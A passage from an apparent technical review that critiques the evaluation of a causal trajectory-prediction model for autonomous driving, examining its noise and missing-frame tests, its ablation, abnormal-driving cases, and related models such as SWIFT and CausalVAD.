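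A more basic problem is that the noise test may not change the positions at all. Wang and colleagues adopt the curvature-based noise variable $\sigma$ from Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues, who gave it to the predictor as an extra input and left the positions unchanged. *Beyond Patterns* doesn't state whether its test does the same, but the results suggest it does. If $\sigma$ were the standard deviation of the position errors in metres, $\alpha=8$ would shift even a steadily moving car by about 8 m at every step, and an error of 1.32 m would be hard to explain.

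If $\sigma$ is an extra input, the test measures how much a predictor relies on a planted correlation. A version of NEST that never received $\sigma$ would keep its clean error of 1.18 m at every noise level, which is lower than the causal predictor's 1.32 m.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and 2 in training and to 8 and 16 in the test, but do not say whether the other predictors had the same training. If they did not, the comparison favours the causal predictor, since it alone had been trained with the variable. Even with equal training, the causal predictor's error grew no less than the others' as the noise increased. Doubling $\alpha$ from 8 to 16 raised its error and PGP's by 0.08 m, and Q-EANet's and DEMO's by only 0.06 m.

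### An advantage from training on zeros

The missing-frame test is closer to a real sensor fault because the predictor loses measurements, but the loss is mild. At two samples a second, a nuScenes history usually has only four or five frames, so deleting 20% removes about one. As in other tests with random deletion, interpolation might restore much of the missing data, but Wang and colleagues do not include it as a baseline.

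The software replaces the deleted frames with zeros, and the causal predictor also uses zeros for its blank history. If the predictor enters these zeros as positions, its network processes an all-zero history in every training step and learns to make the resulting output useful for the subtraction. The network may then handle a few zeros among real positions better than one trained without missing frames. This advantage would come from training on zeros rather than from the causal method.

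The description does not specify whether the zeros replace the positions or the features that the network computes from them. If they replace the features, the advantage would probably be smaller. A simple check would be to train NEST on histories with randomly zeroed frames and repeat the test. Another would be to mark the gaps with a validity flag, or fill them by interpolation, for all five predictors.

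The ordinary predictors also differ in robustness. With 20% of the frames zeroed, PGP degrades by 17% and NEST by 9%, a bigger gap than the one between NEST and the causal predictor. Design choices unrelated to causality can therefore matter at least as much as causal ones.

### An ablation without faults

Wang and colleagues measured what causal inference contributes by removing it from their network. They took out the diffusion-based adjustment and the counterfactual branches in both fusion modules, and replaced the causal decoder with a simple recurrent one. These changes raised minADE on clean nuScenes data by 36%, from 1.17 to 1.59 m. On ApolloScape, a dataset of urban traffic in China, the weighted average error rose from 1.07 to 1.33 m.

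The ablation changes several parts at once, so it cannot show which of them matters. The weaker version is also an unusually poor predictor. Its error of 1.59 m is higher than the 1.53 m of LaPred, a 2021 model, and far higher than NEST's 1.18 m, and neither model uses causal inference. The error may have increased mainly because the rest of the network works badly without the removed parts.

As with CaDeT, an improvement this large on clean data suggests that it comes from something other than removing spurious correlations, such as the extra capacity of the added components or random variation during training.

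The ablation does not cover noise or missing frames. Suppose zeroing 40% of the frames raised the error of the version without causal parts from 1.59 to 1.71 m. That 8% increase would match the full predictor's, so the causal parts would have improved accuracy but not robustness. If the error rose to 2.1 m instead, the evidence that the causal parts improve robustness would be much stronger.

Wang and colleagues also added their causal components to PGP. This comparison is fairer because the rest of the predictor stays closer to the original. For this test, they show individual nuScenes scenes where roads fork but do not report average errors or apply any sensor faults.

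To test performance in new locations, they divide nuScenes into four subsets, train on one and test on the others. A statistical test confirmed that driving behaviour differs between the subsets, but with enough data such a test detects even small differences, so the result doesn't show that the subsets are very different.

### Abnormal driving

Wang and colleagues' experiments do not cover abnormal driving, but counterfactual subtraction might help in some cases. When a driver is about to run a red light, the surroundings suggest that the car will stop, while its history suggests that it will keep going. Subtracting the forecast made with a blank history gives the surroundings less weight, which would be right for this driver.

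The forecast would be wrong for a driver who is about to brake for a pedestrian but hasn't yet slowed down. Testing the method separately on drivers who break the rules and drivers who follow them would show whether it improves forecasts for rule-breakers but worsens them for everyone else.

### Replication and newer models

A search found no released code for the predictor in *Beyond Patterns* and no independent replication. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check how the noise is added to the input, or run the version without causal parts under the same faults.

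Several of the same researchers have since developed *SWIFT*, a predictor without causal adjustment (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026). It chooses links between road users so that information can travel quickly across the whole scene, and adapts these links to traffic density. They report that it is more robust to noisy observations and gives better results in unseen locations. A useful comparison would test *SWIFT* and the group's earlier causal predictor with the same noise and the same deleted frames.

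*CausalVAD* applies back-door adjustment to VAD, an end-to-end driving network. It runs a trained VAD over the training data and clusters the resulting features, and these clusters serve as the values of the confounder. New modules then estimate the part of a road user's features that could be predicted from the map clusters, and subtract a share of it. This is meant to stop the planner from learning, for example, to slow down at every junction because other cars often brake there.

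*CausalVAD* also uses a subtraction instead of the average in the back-door formula, but its design allows a cleaner experiment. It keeps VAD's architecture and training loss and adds only the new modules, so comparing it with the original VAD shows what the modules change. To test whether the clusters matter, researchers could train a third version with the same modules but randomly chosen vectors in place of the clusters, and give all three the same faulty sensor data.
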